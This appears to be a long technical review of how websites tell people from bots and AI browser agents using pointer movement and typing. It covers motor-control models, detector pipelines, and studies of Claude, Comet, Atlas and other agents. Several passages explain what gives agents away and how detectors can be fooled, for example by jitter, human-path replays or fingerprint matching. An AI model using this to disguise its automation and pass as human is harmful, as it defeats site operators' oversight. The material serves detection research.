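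The two-thirds power law may not be a separate rule of the nervous system. Minimum-jerk movements also slow down in bends, and Harris and Wolpert got an exponent of 0.32 when they simulated an arm drawing ellipses as accurately as possible. Fischer and colleagues cite another simulation, in which a model of the arm learned mid-air movements by trial and error. Its movements followed both Fitts's law and the two-thirds power law, so movements can show both regularities without coming from a real hand.

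The law is of limited use for a single click, because most direct movements are nearly straight. A straight line has an infinite radius of curvature, for which the formula gives an infinite speed. The law is more useful when a person steers around something, for example to keep a menu open while moving to one of its items.

### A movement as a sum of strokes

Réjean Plamondon, an engineer who studied handwriting, began with the individual stroke. A command from the brain passes through many stages of nerve and muscle before the hand moves. If each stage lengthens the response by some proportion, the proportions multiply. The product of many such factors tends towards a lognormal distribution, in the same way that a sum of many small effects tends towards a normal one. In this theory, the speed of a stroke is:

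v(t) = D / (σ√(2π)(t − t₀)) × exp(−(ln(t − t₀) − μ)² / (2σ²)), for t > t₀

D is the length of the stroke, and t₀ is when the command starts. The parameters μ and σ set the delay and spread of the response on a logarithmic time scale.

For a lognormal stroke of 400 pixels with t₀ = 0, μ = −1.2 and σ = 0.3, the speed peaks at about 1,850 pixels per second after 0.275 seconds. The cursor has covered about 153 pixels by then and travels the other 247 while slowing down, because the speed curve rises quickly and has a longer tail. A minimum-jerk movement always covers half the distance before the peak.

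The sigma-lognormal model describes a whole movement as a sum of such strokes, each with its own direction. *Image-driven Robot Drawing with Rapid Lognormal Movements* (2025) explains that two strokes blend into a smooth transition if the second begins before the first has finished. An aimed movement might consist of a stroke of 385 pixels and a corrective stroke of 15 pixels that starts a third of a second later. The model can therefore represent corrections, which minimum jerk leaves out.

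*Omnis Prædictio* (2020), a paper on predicting how people draw gestures on a touchscreen, calls lognormal models arguably the most accurate descriptions of human movement in the scientific literature. It bases this partly on a paper that Plamondon himself co-wrote. It also reports that lognormal and minimum-jerk theory are linked and give similar speed curves from different arguments.

The model fits accurately partly because it has many parameters. In two dimensions, each stroke usually has six, because its direction can change between its beginning and its end, so three strokes have 18. A 0.6-second movement that a page samples 60 times a second has about 37 points, or 74 coordinates. Fitting these closely with 18 parameters is less surprising than it would be with minimum jerk, which needs only the two end points and the times.

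Researchers also disagree about whether single strokes are lopsided. Ham and Boudaoud use a related formula with a definite end, T₁, as well as a start, T₀. It replaces ln(t − t₀) with ln((t − T₀)/(T₁ − t)), which makes the curve symmetrical. It fitted nearly all the single strokes in their data. They warn that a formula that allows lopsided strokes may fit two overlapping strokes as one. Fischer and colleagues likewise found that the first stroke of a mouse movement is nearly symmetrical. A long tail in a record could therefore come from one lopsided stroke or from a hidden correction.

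The sigma-lognormal model can also generate movements. The robot-drawing researchers use it to plan a robot's pen strokes, choosing the parameters so that the drawing matches an image. A good fit therefore does not show that a hand made the movement.

### What is left after the mouse and the browser

These models all describe the hand, but a web page receives cursor positions, and pointer acceleration changes the shape of the movement between the two. Suppose, as a simplification, that the distance the cursor moves per centimetre of mouse movement is proportional to the square root of the mouse's speed. For a perfect minimum-jerk hand movement, the cursor's speed still rises and falls symmetrically, but its peak is 2.19 times the average instead of 1.875. A 400-pixel movement in 0.6 seconds then peaks at 1,458 pixels per second instead of 1,250. In bends, the exponent of the power law rises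 from 0.33 to 0.43. A page generally has no access to the visitor's mouse settings, so its measurements cannot be expected to match the theoretical values exactly.

Rounding to whole pixels does more damage to some quantities than to others, because each step from position to speed, acceleration and jerk magnifies the errors. For the same 400-pixel movement, sampled every 16 milliseconds, the errors compare with the true values as follows:

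| Quantity | Largest true value | Typical error from rounding | Error as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (pixels per second) | 1,250 | 26 | 2% |
| Acceleration (pixels per second²) | 6,415 | 2,760 | 43% |
| Jerk (pixels per second³) | 111,000 | 315,000 | 280% |

The typical error is the standard deviation, assuming that the rounding errors of neighbouring positions are independent. The error in jerk is almost three times the largest true value, so a site can't tell from raw positions whether the jerk is low, though it can check whether the speed follows the minimum-jerk curve. Smoothing the record first reduces the error but also makes any movement look smoother.

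The sampling rate limits how well a site can separate overlapping strokes. Ham and Boudaoud recommend recording at more than ten times the Nyquist rate, which is twice the highest frequency in the signal. When preparing their data, they remove frequencies above a limit of 7 to 11 Hz. For a limit of 10 Hz, the recommended rate would be more than 200 positions per second. They used a mouse that reported 1,000 times a second and switched pointer acceleration off. A typical page log has about 60 positions a second and reflects whatever pointer acceleration the visitor uses.

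Larger corrections are still visible after sampling and rounding. A correction of 10 pixels that lasts 0.15 seconds leaves about nine samples and peaks at 125 pixels per second, or about two pixels per sample. A correction of 2 pixels appears as two one-pixel steps, which look the same as rounding error. An ordinary record can therefore show the overall rise and fall of speed, a long slow approach, a clear second stroke and the scatter of the end points. It provides little information about how sharply the hand began to move or how many small adjustments it made.

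### Whether tremor is visible

Everyone's hands shake slightly, at about 8 to 12 Hz. This physiological tremor could seem like an ideal sign of a human user, since a program has no muscles. A web page's sampling rate is high enough in principle to capture it, since 60 samples a second can capture frequencies up to 30 Hz. A 10 Hz tremor would get six samples per cycle.

The size of the tremor is a bigger obstacle. For a healthy hand in the air, it is usually a small fraction of a millimetre. If a mouse sends 800 counts per inch and moves the cursor one pixel per count, one pixel corresponds to 0.032 millimetres on the desk. A back-and-forth movement of 0.1 millimetres would then be about three pixels, which is visible. But the desk supports the hand, and friction holds the mouse in place. If this support and friction reduce the tremor to 0.01 millimetres, only a third of a pixel is left, and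 the cursor usually stays still, as it normally does when a person rests a hand on the mouse.

While the cursor is moving, a tremor smaller than a pixel can still affect which way a position is rounded, so a statistical analysis could in theory recover the tremor from many samples. But corrections lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds also change the cursor's speed at frequencies that overlap with those of tremor, and a 0.6-second movement contains only five to seven cycles of tremor, too few to separate the two reliably.

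Sampling can also create a false tremor. If a mouse sensor or a vibrating desk adds a 50 Hz movement and the page takes 60 samples a second, the movement appears in the record at 10 Hz, the difference between the two rates. Ham and Boudaoud filter out rapid changes so that their method does not fit strokes to measurement artefacts, but this also removes much of the tremor band.

The absence of tremor from an ordinary mouse recording is not evidence that a program moved the pointer, and an apparent 10 Hz rhythm is only weak evidence that a person did. Tremor is easier to detect with a very sensitive mouse and a long recording, or in a person whose tremor is unusually large, so a test that relied on it would work best for people whose movements differ most from the average.

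### Why a perfect curve is suspicious

People follow the minimum-jerk curve only approximately. If a cursor covers 400 pixels and every recorded position is within half a pixel of the curve, software most likely calculated the path. Suppose a person typically strays from the curve by 5 pixels. Neighbouring points stray together, so the 37 recorded positions might amount to only five independent deviations. The chance that all five are smaller than half a pixel is then about 3 in a million. Pointer acceleration makes a perfect match even less likely, because the hand would have to deviate from the ideal movement by exactly enough to cancel it.

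This reasoning applies only to fairly long movements. In a 10-pixel movement, rounding leaves so few distinct positions that a human movement may match the formula by chance. Even in a long movement, a match shows only that software shaped the path. The software could be an AI agent's automation interface, an ordinary script or a program that steadies the cursor for its user.

Adding random jitter to a perfect curve can hide it from a simple comparison, but human deviations follow patterns. Fast strokes miss by more than slow ones, small targets need longer corrections, and errors that would cause a miss shrink as the cursor approaches the button. A site generally has to compare several movements by the same visitor to check for these patterns. Even then, a match does not prove that a person is present, because the noisy feedback models in software published by Fischer and colleagues reproduce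 much of the variation in people's movements. They published the software to help researchers simulate and analyse how people use interfaces.

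## From cursor record to verdict: how behavioural detectors work

Motor models describe how people usually move a cursor, but a detector must decide whether one particular visitor is human. An early test, described in *Securing Web Service by Automatic Robot Detection* (2006), checked only whether the visitor used the mouse. If a browser ran the page's script but never produced a mouse event, Park, Pai and colleagues inferred that a robot was probably in control. This test misses any program that sends mouse events, so later detectors examine how the cursor moves. They divide the record into movements, calculate features of each one, run a classifier on those features and combine the results over a session.

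### Cutting the record into movements

A movement record does not mark where one movement ends and the next begins, so a detector needs a rule for dividing it. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2013), in *Blog or block*, built a detector for programs that post spam comments on blogs. They grouped consecutive cursor positions into one movement if each came within 0.4 seconds of the last. If a click followed within another 0.4 seconds, they counted the movement and click as a single "point-and-click" action. They also counted drags, keystrokes and separate clicks as actions.

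The length of the permitted gap affects how a record is divided into movements, and therefore every later step. If a person hesitates for 0.3 seconds halfway to a button, Chu and colleagues' rule produces one slow movement, while a rule with a limit of 0.1 seconds would produce two quick ones. A detector trained on records divided by one rule would therefore misread records divided by the other.

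*Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, a 2025 survey by Subash, Song and colleagues, describes several alternatives. Some researchers also use movements that do not end in a click, which are much more common than those that do. Others cut the record after a fixed number of positions, such as 3 or 10. On a page that logs 60 positions a second, 10 positions cover only 0.15 seconds. Such a short piece shows local speed and direction, but usually not the whole rise and fall of speed or the correction near the target. A few researchers skip the cutting rules and give an image of the cursor's path to a neural network designed for pictures.

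### Turning movements into features

Suppose a page records the cursor at (100, 100), (112, 105) and (124, 100), with 16 milliseconds between samples. Each step is 13 pixels long, so the speed is about 810 pixels per second in both. The path is 26 pixels long, but its ends are 24 pixels apart, so its path efficiency is 24/26, or 0.92. The direction changes by about 45 degrees at the middle point. If the logger had missed that point, the same movement would look straight, with an efficiency of 1.

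Subash and colleagues counted nearly 90 such features in the research on mouse dynamics. The most common are the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of speed, acceleration and angular velocity, together with jerk, elapsed time and average curvature. Relatively few features test a prediction of motor theory:

| Feature | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Movement time against target distance and width | Whether harder targets take longer | Fitts's law |
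| Peak speed divided by average speed | Shape of the speed curve | Minimum-jerk and lognormal models |
| Number, size and timing of strokes | Corrections near the target | Submovements, sigma-lognormal model |
| Speed in relation to curvature | Slowing down in bends | Two-thirds power law |
| Path efficiency | Directness of the path | Useful statistic |
| Pause before the click | Hesitation or checking | Useful statistic |
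| Average and maximum speed | Pace, which also depends on mouse settings | Useful statistic |
| Regularity of event times | Whether a timer may control the input | Useful statistic |

A theory predicts what people outside the training data will do, whereas a useful statistic is reliable only if new visitors resemble the old ones. In Chu and colleagues' data, for example, only 29% of human point-and-click movements had a path efficiency above 0.94, compared with 59% of bot movements. The minimum-jerk model predicts a straight path, which would suggest the opposite result. Path efficiency was useful because the bots moved too straight, and it would lose its value against a bot that moved in curves.

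The popularity of jerk is surprising, because rounding cursor positions to whole pixels makes it very unreliable. Jerk may still help a classifier, since different mice and browsers produce different errors, but the classifier is then partly recognising the equipment.

Chu and colleagues also measured how predictable a visitor's timing was. If a program alternates between waits of 50 and 250 milliseconds, each wait taken alone has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss. But anyone who knows the last wait can predict the next one, so the conditional entropy is zero. People's timing is less regular. A complication is that most long patterns occur only once in a short record, which makes them look perfectly predictable. The team corrected for this with the formula:

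CCE = CE + p × E₁

CE is the measured conditional entropy, p is the share of patterns that occur only once, and E₁ is the entropy of single waits. The calculation used a visitor's whole log because one action contains too few events.

Detectors can also work without hand-made features. In *User Re-Authentication via Mouse Movements and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Houssel and Leiva (2024) gave a neural network only the cursor's coordinates and reported that it recognised users better than earlier methods. However, this approach makes it harder to find out which property of the record led to a verdict.

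### Training a classifier and adding up a session

A classifier learns from examples that researchers have labelled. Chu and colleagues used a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features, ending in the label "human" or "bot". An algorithm builds the tree by choosing the questions that most reduce uncertainty about the label.

One question usually contributes little. If half of a set of movements are human and half come from bots, the uncertainty about each label is 1 bit. Based on Chu and colleagues' figures, learning whether a movement's efficiency is above 0.94 reduces that uncertainty only to about 0.93 bits. Their finished tree had 28 questions and 29 possible end points. Other detectors use a random forest, which combines many decision trees to produce a score that the site compares with its threshold.

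Verdicts based on a few movements are unreliable, so most detectors combine several verdicts. Chu and colleagues classified actions in groups of four and gave each visitor the label that most of their groups received. If each group has a 70% chance of being labelled correctly and the errors are independent, the majority label is right about 84% of the time with 5 groups and about 98% with 25.

The classifier's errors on the same visitor are often related, however. If an unusual mouse or a stiff wrist makes 70% of one person's groups look like a bot's, a majority vote over 25 groups will be wrong about 98% of the time. Collecting more data makes the verdict more accurate for people whose groups the classifier usually gets right, but less accurate for people whose groups it usually gets wrong.

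### Recognising a particular person

Many of these methods come from authentication, which checks whether the visitor is the account holder. The system compares new movements with a stored profile. It can reject the account holder (a false rejection) or accept someone else (a false acceptance). Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal.

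In 2011, Zheng and colleagues tested this approach on 30 people in a controlled setting and 1,000 web users recorded by a script. According to lecture slides from Stanford, the equal error rate was 1.3% for point-and-click movements, but verification took 38 minutes because people clicked only about once every two minutes. With movements that did not end in a click, verification took 3 minutes and the equal error rate was 1.9%. Both times correspond to about 20 movements. Such waits are practical for monitoring a long work session, but most visits to an online shop are too short.

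Zheng and colleagues relied on angles because these depend less on the device. Doubling the cursor's speed in the settings changes every speed and distance in the record, but it only enlarges the path and leaves its angles the same. *An Efficient User Verification System Using Angle-Based Mouse Movement Biometrics* (2016), the later journal version, describes these point-by-point angles as the system's key feature. The team also trained a model on data from a work desktop and tested it on data from a home laptop.

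Subash and colleagues report that speed and acceleration are poor features for comparing people because they depend on the type of mouse, its sensitivity and the screen resolution. Even on the same device, accuracy can fall sharply on new data. In a 2021 study by Siddiqui and colleagues, ten people played Minecraft on the same desktop computer. A random forest reached 92.73% accuracy within the training data but only 61.60% on a separate test set. The model had probably learned details of particular recordings rather than the players' lasting habits.

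There is less evidence about changes over months or years. Many researchers assume that practice, ageing and illness alter how a person uses a mouse, but Subash and colleagues found no experiment that proved it and no mouse-based system that adapts to such changes. Some systems that recognise typing do adapt, by replacing old samples in the profile with recent ones they have accepted. However, if such a system accepts an impostor once, it may add the impostor's behaviour to the profile.

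Telling people from bots avoids some of these difficulties. A site doesn't need a profile of the visitor, and a person who gets faster with practice still moves like a person. But "bot", unlike "human", isn't a natural category. In practice it means the programs the researchers happened to use, and a newer program may have little in common with them.

### Telling people from scripted bots

The best-known experiments of this kind used scripted bots and predate today's computer-use agents, so their error rates do not show how well the same methods detect such agents.

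Chu and colleagues collected unusually realistic human data by recording 1,078 signed-in members of a busy blog site during several two-hour periods on one day. The site's moderators had checked the members' registrations, so the team could be fairly confident that the members were human. For the bot data, the team ran two kinds of existing tools. One kind moved the mouse, scrolled and typed with constant or random settings, and the other replayed recordings of a person filling in a form. The data contained 207 hours of human activity, 30 hours from the first kind of bot and 2 hours from the second.

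On average, the human cursor moved at 427 pixels per second and the bot cursor at 1,521. Detection improved considerably as the system saw more actions:

| Actions per visitor | Scripted bots detected | Replay bots detected | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.2% | 63.6% | 0.28% |
| 48 | 82.0% | 77.8% | 0.27% |
| 96 | 98.2% | 94.5% | 0.17% |
| Entire log | 99.6% | 96.6% | 0.04% |

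The last column comes from tests with both kinds of bot together. The system detected these bots 97.9% of the time after 96 actions. Chu and colleagues deliberately accepted more missed bots to flag fewer people. A false positive rate of 0.17% would mean wrongly flagging about two of the 1,078 members.

The detection rates would probably be lower on a site that faces unfamiliar bots. The team split the data at random into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine, so the test bots came from the same tools as the training bots. The actions also included keystrokes, so the rates do not measure detection from mouse movement alone.

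In *Detection of Advanced Web Bots by Combining Web Logs with Mouse Behavioural Biometrics*, Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues (2021) compared two levels of bot. Their "moderate" bots followed random links without waiting and moved the cursor between them in straight lines. Their "advanced" bots preferred links on the same topic, usually paused as if to read, and swept the cursor from left to right along the text.

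Four classifiers in the detector examined the server's log of page requests, using features such as browsing speed and the share of requests that were for images. A neural network examined an image of the cursor's path on each page, in which each point's value showed how long the cursor had stayed there. If the network's score was very high or very low, the detector used that score alone. Otherwise, it averaged that score with the one from the log.

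In the first experiment, each test contained 15 human sessions and 15 bot sessions:

| Evidence used | Accuracy, moderate bots | Accuracy, advanced bots | Human sessions wrongly flagged, advanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page requests only | 90% | 87% | 1 of 15 |
| Mouse only | 100% | 93% | 2 of 15 |
| Flag if either does | 97% | 90% | 3 of 15 |
| Average of both | 100% | 97% | 0 of 15 |
| Mouse first, average if unsure | 100% | 100% | 0 of 15 |

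Flagging every visitor that either method flagged combined the false positives of both, while averaging the two methods removed them. Adding a second detector can therefore increase false positives if the site combines the two badly.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Even with 15 independent sessions, zero errors would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 18%, and these sessions weren't independent, because the researchers produced all the human sessions themselves. The bots also moved in fixed steps of 1, 8 or 18 pixels, so the network may have learned to recognise the spacing of the points instead of the shape of the movement.

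A second experiment used 28 new participants, who made two visits each, and kept the people in the training data separate from those in the test. Iliou and colleagues report that both methods worked considerably better than in the first experiment, apparently because the new participants behaved in more varied ways while the bots resembled one another. Combining the sources helped when the test mixed the two kinds of bot, but it was not significantly better than using the mouse alone when the test included only advanced bots.

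*BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) makes the most direct use of motor theory. Its detector uses the sigma-lognormal model to break a movement's speed curve into overlapping strokes, then passes the properties of those strokes to an ordinary classifier as features.

They also generated artificial movements to address the shortage of realistic bots to train on. One program used mathematical functions, and another used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces movements and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The training and test data combined these movements with recordings from 58 people. The paper gives the total as 15,000 movements in one place and 10,000 in another.

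Acien and colleagues' detector averaged 93% accuracy against highly realistic bots using a single movement, whereas Chu and colleagues' system needed 96 actions for its main result. Acien and colleagues also report that adding existing mouse features raised accuracy by more than 36% in relative terms. A 36% increase from 93% would exceed 100%, so the figure presumably refers to a reduction in the error rate, from 7% to about 4.5%.

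Training on artificial movements lets a detector learn from bots that are not yet common on the web, but it prepares the detector only for movements like those the generators produce. The results show that stroke features can separate people from these particular generators, but they do not rule out bots that can reproduce human motor skills.

### Replays of human movement

A replay bot records a person's movements and sends them to a page later. Because a hand produced the original movement, the replay can have a natural speed curve, realistic corrections and a plausible path. Features based on motor theory therefore offer little help, and a detector has to determine whether the movement was made during the current visit.

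Chu and colleagues caught most replays because their replay tool did not reproduce the original timing accurately, and its events were more regular than the person's had been. They acknowledged that a perfect replay would not have this flaw. Iliou and colleagues left replay attacks out of their design and suggested that future work look for similarities between visits.

A site can look for such similarities with dynamic time warping, which compares two sequences while allowing parts of them to run faster or slower. Suppose a cursor's successive horizontal positions are 0, 10, 20 and 30 pixels in one session and 0, 0, 10, 20 and 30 in another, which is the same path with a pause at the start. Comparing the first four positions one by one gives a total difference of 30 pixels. Time warping matches both zeros in the second session with the single zero in the first, so the distance is 0.

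This method works only if people do not repeat themselves too closely. Sadeghpour and Vlajic (2023), in *ReMouse Dataset*, recorded 100 people repeating the same guided task. The minimum time-warping distance they list between two sessions by the same person ranges from 64 to 2,392, with a median of about 285. An exact copy would score zero, so there is some room for a threshold that catches copies without flagging people who repeat a task.

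The wide range makes it harder to choose that threshold, though. Of the 17 users whose listed pair came from sessions numbered above 20, 16 were below the median. Practice may make people more consistent, or a larger number of sessions may contain more similar pairs. Either way, a detector that checks for repeated movements is most likely to misjudge a site's most frequent visitors.

*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026) tested different defences against different kinds of bot, using data that the researchers collected on two websites they had built. Some bots generated artificial movements. Others replayed human movements, either on the site where they had been recorded or on the other site, which had a different layout and task.

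A random forest detected all the artificial movements. It also detected most of the replays from the other site, because the two tasks differed in complexity. Classifiers trained without labelled bots performed poorly on these replays, but a simple rule about the pattern of clicks worked. Such a rule can work because clicks recorded on one page may not make sense on another.

Replays on the original site fit the layout, so the researchers needed time warping to compare them with earlier sessions. This works only if the site has kept the original session, so it fails if the person made the recording elsewhere or the site has deleted it. The method also gives the site a reason to keep detailed movement records for longer, which increases the risk to visitors' privacy.

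### Precursor, a detector in use

In July 2026, Cloudflare launched Precursor, a commercial detector that follows visitors through the whole session. Cloudflare's existing check, Turnstile, mainly examines them at particular moments such as login or checkout. Elmore and Wolters (2026) explain in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare adds a script to a customer's web pages as they pass through its network. The script records pointer movement, keyboard activity, changes in which part of the page is active, and whether the page is visible. It sends these data to Cloudflare's servers at regular intervals.

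Several programs on the servers then check whether the signals are consistent with each other. One compares pointer activity with how long the page was visible. Another checks that keyboard events occur only while a text field is active. This check must be more complicated in practice, because people also press the space bar to scroll and the Tab key to move between links. Elmore and Wolters do not explain how Precursor treats such keys.

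Precursor accumulates evidence over the session, so a bot cannot discard it by refreshing the page. The results contribute to the visitor's bot score, which customers can use in their security rules. Customers can let Precursor monitor visitors in the background or require those without a verified session to pass a challenge.

Cloudflare's script records the timing and rhythm of typing but not which keys a person presses. The system evaluates overall patterns instead of individual actions, and customers do not see the behavioural signals on their dashboards. Cloudflare also says it does not connect the signals to user accounts, login identities or persistent profiles. These limits make Precursor a tool for detecting automation, not for recognising a particular person. They also rule out comparing visitors with their own past sessions, a possible defence against replay that Elmore and Wolters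 do not discuss.

Elmore and Wolters write that following the whole session improves precision, reduces interruptions for legitimate users and makes automation much more expensive, but the company publishes no error rates. The claims are plausible, since Chu and colleagues' results also improved with longer observation. However, the announcement's only example is an automation library that moves the mouse in perfectly straight lines at the same speed, which is easy to detect.

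Elmore and Wolters also mention hand tremor as a sign of a human user, but they do not say how much weight Precursor gives it. Ordinary mouse recordings often contain no measurable tremor. The missing false positive rate matters mainly because Cloudflare handles so much traffic. Turnstile runs nearly 3 billion times a day, and if Precursor judged that many human visits with a false positive rate of 0.17%, it would wrongly flag about 5 million a day.

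## The input that current AI agents leave behind

Most of the bots in the experiments described so far were scripts, and many of them moved the pointer a lot. In 2026, several research groups recorded computer-use agents instead. Their detectors separated agents from people almost perfectly, at least on the kinds of task they were trained on. Most of the agents hardly moved the pointer, so the detectors could identify them without assessing the quality of their movements.

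### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a test website and asked its visitors to book a flight, to search for keyboards and put three in a shopping cart, and to read a forum thread and post a summary of it. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced each record.

Five of the seven agents were commercial products: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source. Each agent made 1,000 visits. The human data came from 56 students, who did each task three times on their own computers. The paper reports 546 human visits, although 56 students with nine visits each would make only 504.

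Several of these agents are in wide use. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, attributed 47.6% of the agent traffic it observed in June 2026 to Comet, 20.8% to Claude and 16.5% to Atlas. These shares cover only the agents that the company recognised.

The classifier chose among eight labels for each visit, one for people and one for each agent. Wang and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose Comet made 120 visits, and the classifier labeled 100 visits as Comet, 90 of them correctly. Precision is the share of those labels that are correct, 90/100 = 0.90. Recall is the share of Comet's visits that the classifier found, 90/120 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75), or about 0.82.

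The classifier's average F1 was also 0.82 when it used only browser fingerprints, which are characteristics that a browser reports, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. With the 50 behavioural features alone it was 0.999, and with both it was 1.000. Fingerprints did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical ones on the same Mac. Fingerprints would probably work less well in practice than in the experiment, where the students used their own computers and so none of them shared a fingerprint with an agent. An agent that runs in its user's everyday browser could have the same fingerprint as that user.

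Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest, about 1,500 visits, so an F1 of 0.999 means roughly one mistake. But only about 109 of the test visits came from students. Even if the classifier labeled all of those correctly, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 2.7%. It could be even higher among the general public, because the participants were all undergraduates at one university. The researchers also do not report keeping each student's visits entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so the classifier may have trained on other visits by the students it was tested on.

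### One pointer event per click

When one of the seven agents clicked, the page received a single pointer movement event at the target, followed immediately by the press and the release. The page received no pointer movement between clicks, so every click was a jump click. The students' mice sent continuous streams of positions.

The agents' typing was almost as distinctive. The table gives averages in milliseconds:

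| Visitor | How text reached the page | Time between keys | Time each key was down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Keystrokes | 120 | 97 |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes for the last 20 characters, direct insertion before that | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Claude for Chrome | Direct insertion, or keystrokes when told to type | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with a keyboard shortcut | None | 66.6 |
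| Comet | Pasting by software | None | 3.0 (shortcut on Windows) |
| Atlas | Pasting by software | None | None |

The time between keys also varied far more for the students, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for every agent that typed. People often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

Some of the agents' habits would be odd for a human user. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. The forum task required the agents to type their reply, not paste it. Only Claude for Chrome changed its method in response, and it then typed so fast that a 100-character sentence would take well under a second.

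A page may receive events at different intervals from those set in an agent's code. Browser Use's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each one down for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded a wait of 5.3 milliseconds and a hold of 10.2. Wang and colleagues think the browser held events back and then processed them in bursts. If so, such short intervals depend partly on how busy the browser is, and the same agent could produce different values on a slower computer. The researchers ran the local agents on only three computers.

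The agents scrolled differently from one another, as one would expect from how they read a page. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to an element and landed at the same few positions on repeated visits, which suggests that they had the page's structure in advance. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down the page in several bursts, as an agent would if it had to look at each new screen. Browser Use did both. People usually scrolled further and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and longer than people did, so a rule that treated brief scrolling as automated would miss it.

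### A task the classifier had not seen

Real websites are not copies of the researchers' test site. To estimate how well the classifier would cope with a new one, Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third:

| Unseen task | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

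The behavioural score fell sharply, most on the flight-booking form, which has date pickers, menus and many text fields. Features such as the number of changes to form fields depend on the page as much as on the visitor. Browser fingerprints do not change with the task, so adding them restored most of the performance. But the agents ran on the same few computers in training and testing, which makes fingerprints more useful here than they would be on the open web.

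Mistaking one agent for another lowers the F1 score just as mistaking an agent for a person does, so an F1 of 0.63 does not mean that 37% of the agents passed as human. Suppose the classifier identified people and four of the seven agents perfectly but always mistook the other three agents for one another. Five of the eight classes would have an F1 of 1 and three would have an F1 of 0, so the average would be 0.625 even though no agent passed as human. The published scores do not show which labels the classifier confused, but many of the mistakes were probably between agents, since the agents made jump clicks in all three tasks.

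A site would also have to wait for behavioural evidence to accumulate. The classifier kept improving for about three minutes when it used behaviour alone, and most agents had finished the task by then. When it also used browser fingerprints, its performance levelled off after about a minute.

### Claude through Playwright

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* focuses on one agent, Claude. The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, across ten tasks including logging in, filling in a form and reading Wikipedia. They compared these sessions with human recordings from a public dataset and with simulated bots, whose features they drew at random from statistical distributions.

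The researchers trained four detectors on data from people and bots only, then tested them on the agent sessions. A simple neural network classed 39.1% of the sessions as human. SAINT, a neural network designed for tables of features, classed 34.5% as human, and a random forest 30.0%. XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, classed none as human. The researchers then added a third label, "agent", and retrained three types of detector. None of them missed an agent session in 30 runs. Each run tested about 154 agent sessions, so a run without a miss is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.4%.

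The researchers attribute the earlier failures to the labels, arguing that a detector with only "human" and "bot" cannot represent a visitor that is neither. But the new detectors had agent sessions in their training data as well as an additional label, and those sessions alone could explain the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that a two-label detector would class agents as bots if its training data included agents labelled that way. XGBoost, trained with two labels and no agent examples, still caught every agent. A more cautious conclusion is that a detector can fail badly on a type of visitor missing from its training data, and that some classifiers fail much worse than others.

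The researchers trained 9,401 detectors on different combinations of features to find out which features mattered. Using only two features, the number of pointer movement events per second and the variation in how long clicks lasted, a detector could catch every agent without mislabelling any person or bot as an agent. One single-feature detector also caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent.

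Detection relied on traces of Playwright, which did not produce the continuous stream of pointer and scroll-wheel events that a physical mouse does. The researchers had expected an agent's pauses to identify it, since it has to wait for the language model before each burst of actions, but the several features they designed to capture this rhythm were all unnecessary.

The detectors also caught all 524 sessions in which the agent replayed recorded human cursor paths. The replay changed the path, but the click still came from the automation interface with no pointer movement leading directly to it, and scrolling still produced no wheel events. A human path is therefore not enough to avoid detection if the events around it look automated, but these sessions do not show that a detector could recognise a replayed path by its shape.

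If a site identifies AI agents by evidence that comes from Playwright, it might give the same label to an ordinary Playwright script with no language model behind it. The label "agent" may then in practice mean "controlled through this kind of interface". The experiment could not test whether this happens, because its bots were simulated feature values and not recordings of real scripts.

The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms, scrolled and typed, so a detector could have learned to tell the tasks apart instead of humans from agents. When the researchers removed the features for typing, scrolling and pauses to check for this, the detectors still identified every agent. But they kept the rate of pointer movement, which also depends on the task. Someone solving a CAPTCHA moves the mouse almost continuously, while someone reading an article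 may not touch it for a minute.

The recording methods also differed. The human recordings typically contained 240 positions a second, which the researchers reduced to 60, while the agent recordings consisted of browser events. Some of the difference in event rates could therefore come from the recorder. Wang and colleagues' study avoids these problems because its people and agents did the same tasks on the same site with the same logger. It found the same lack of pointer movement, so the difference is unlikely to come only from mismatched data.

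The detectors scored perfectly on agents but mislabeled some human sessions, on average about 1.5% for SAINT and about 0.7% for the other two. They classed nearly all of these sessions as bots rather than agents, but a site that blocked both would still wrongly block these people.

### Agents that move the pointer a little

Some recordings contain more than isolated jumps. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each on their test pages, using more recent models in some cases, such as GPT-6.1 Sol for the ChatGPT agent. On the pages with an email field, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents moved the pointer more than 150 pixels in total. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, and Skyvern generally moved it less.

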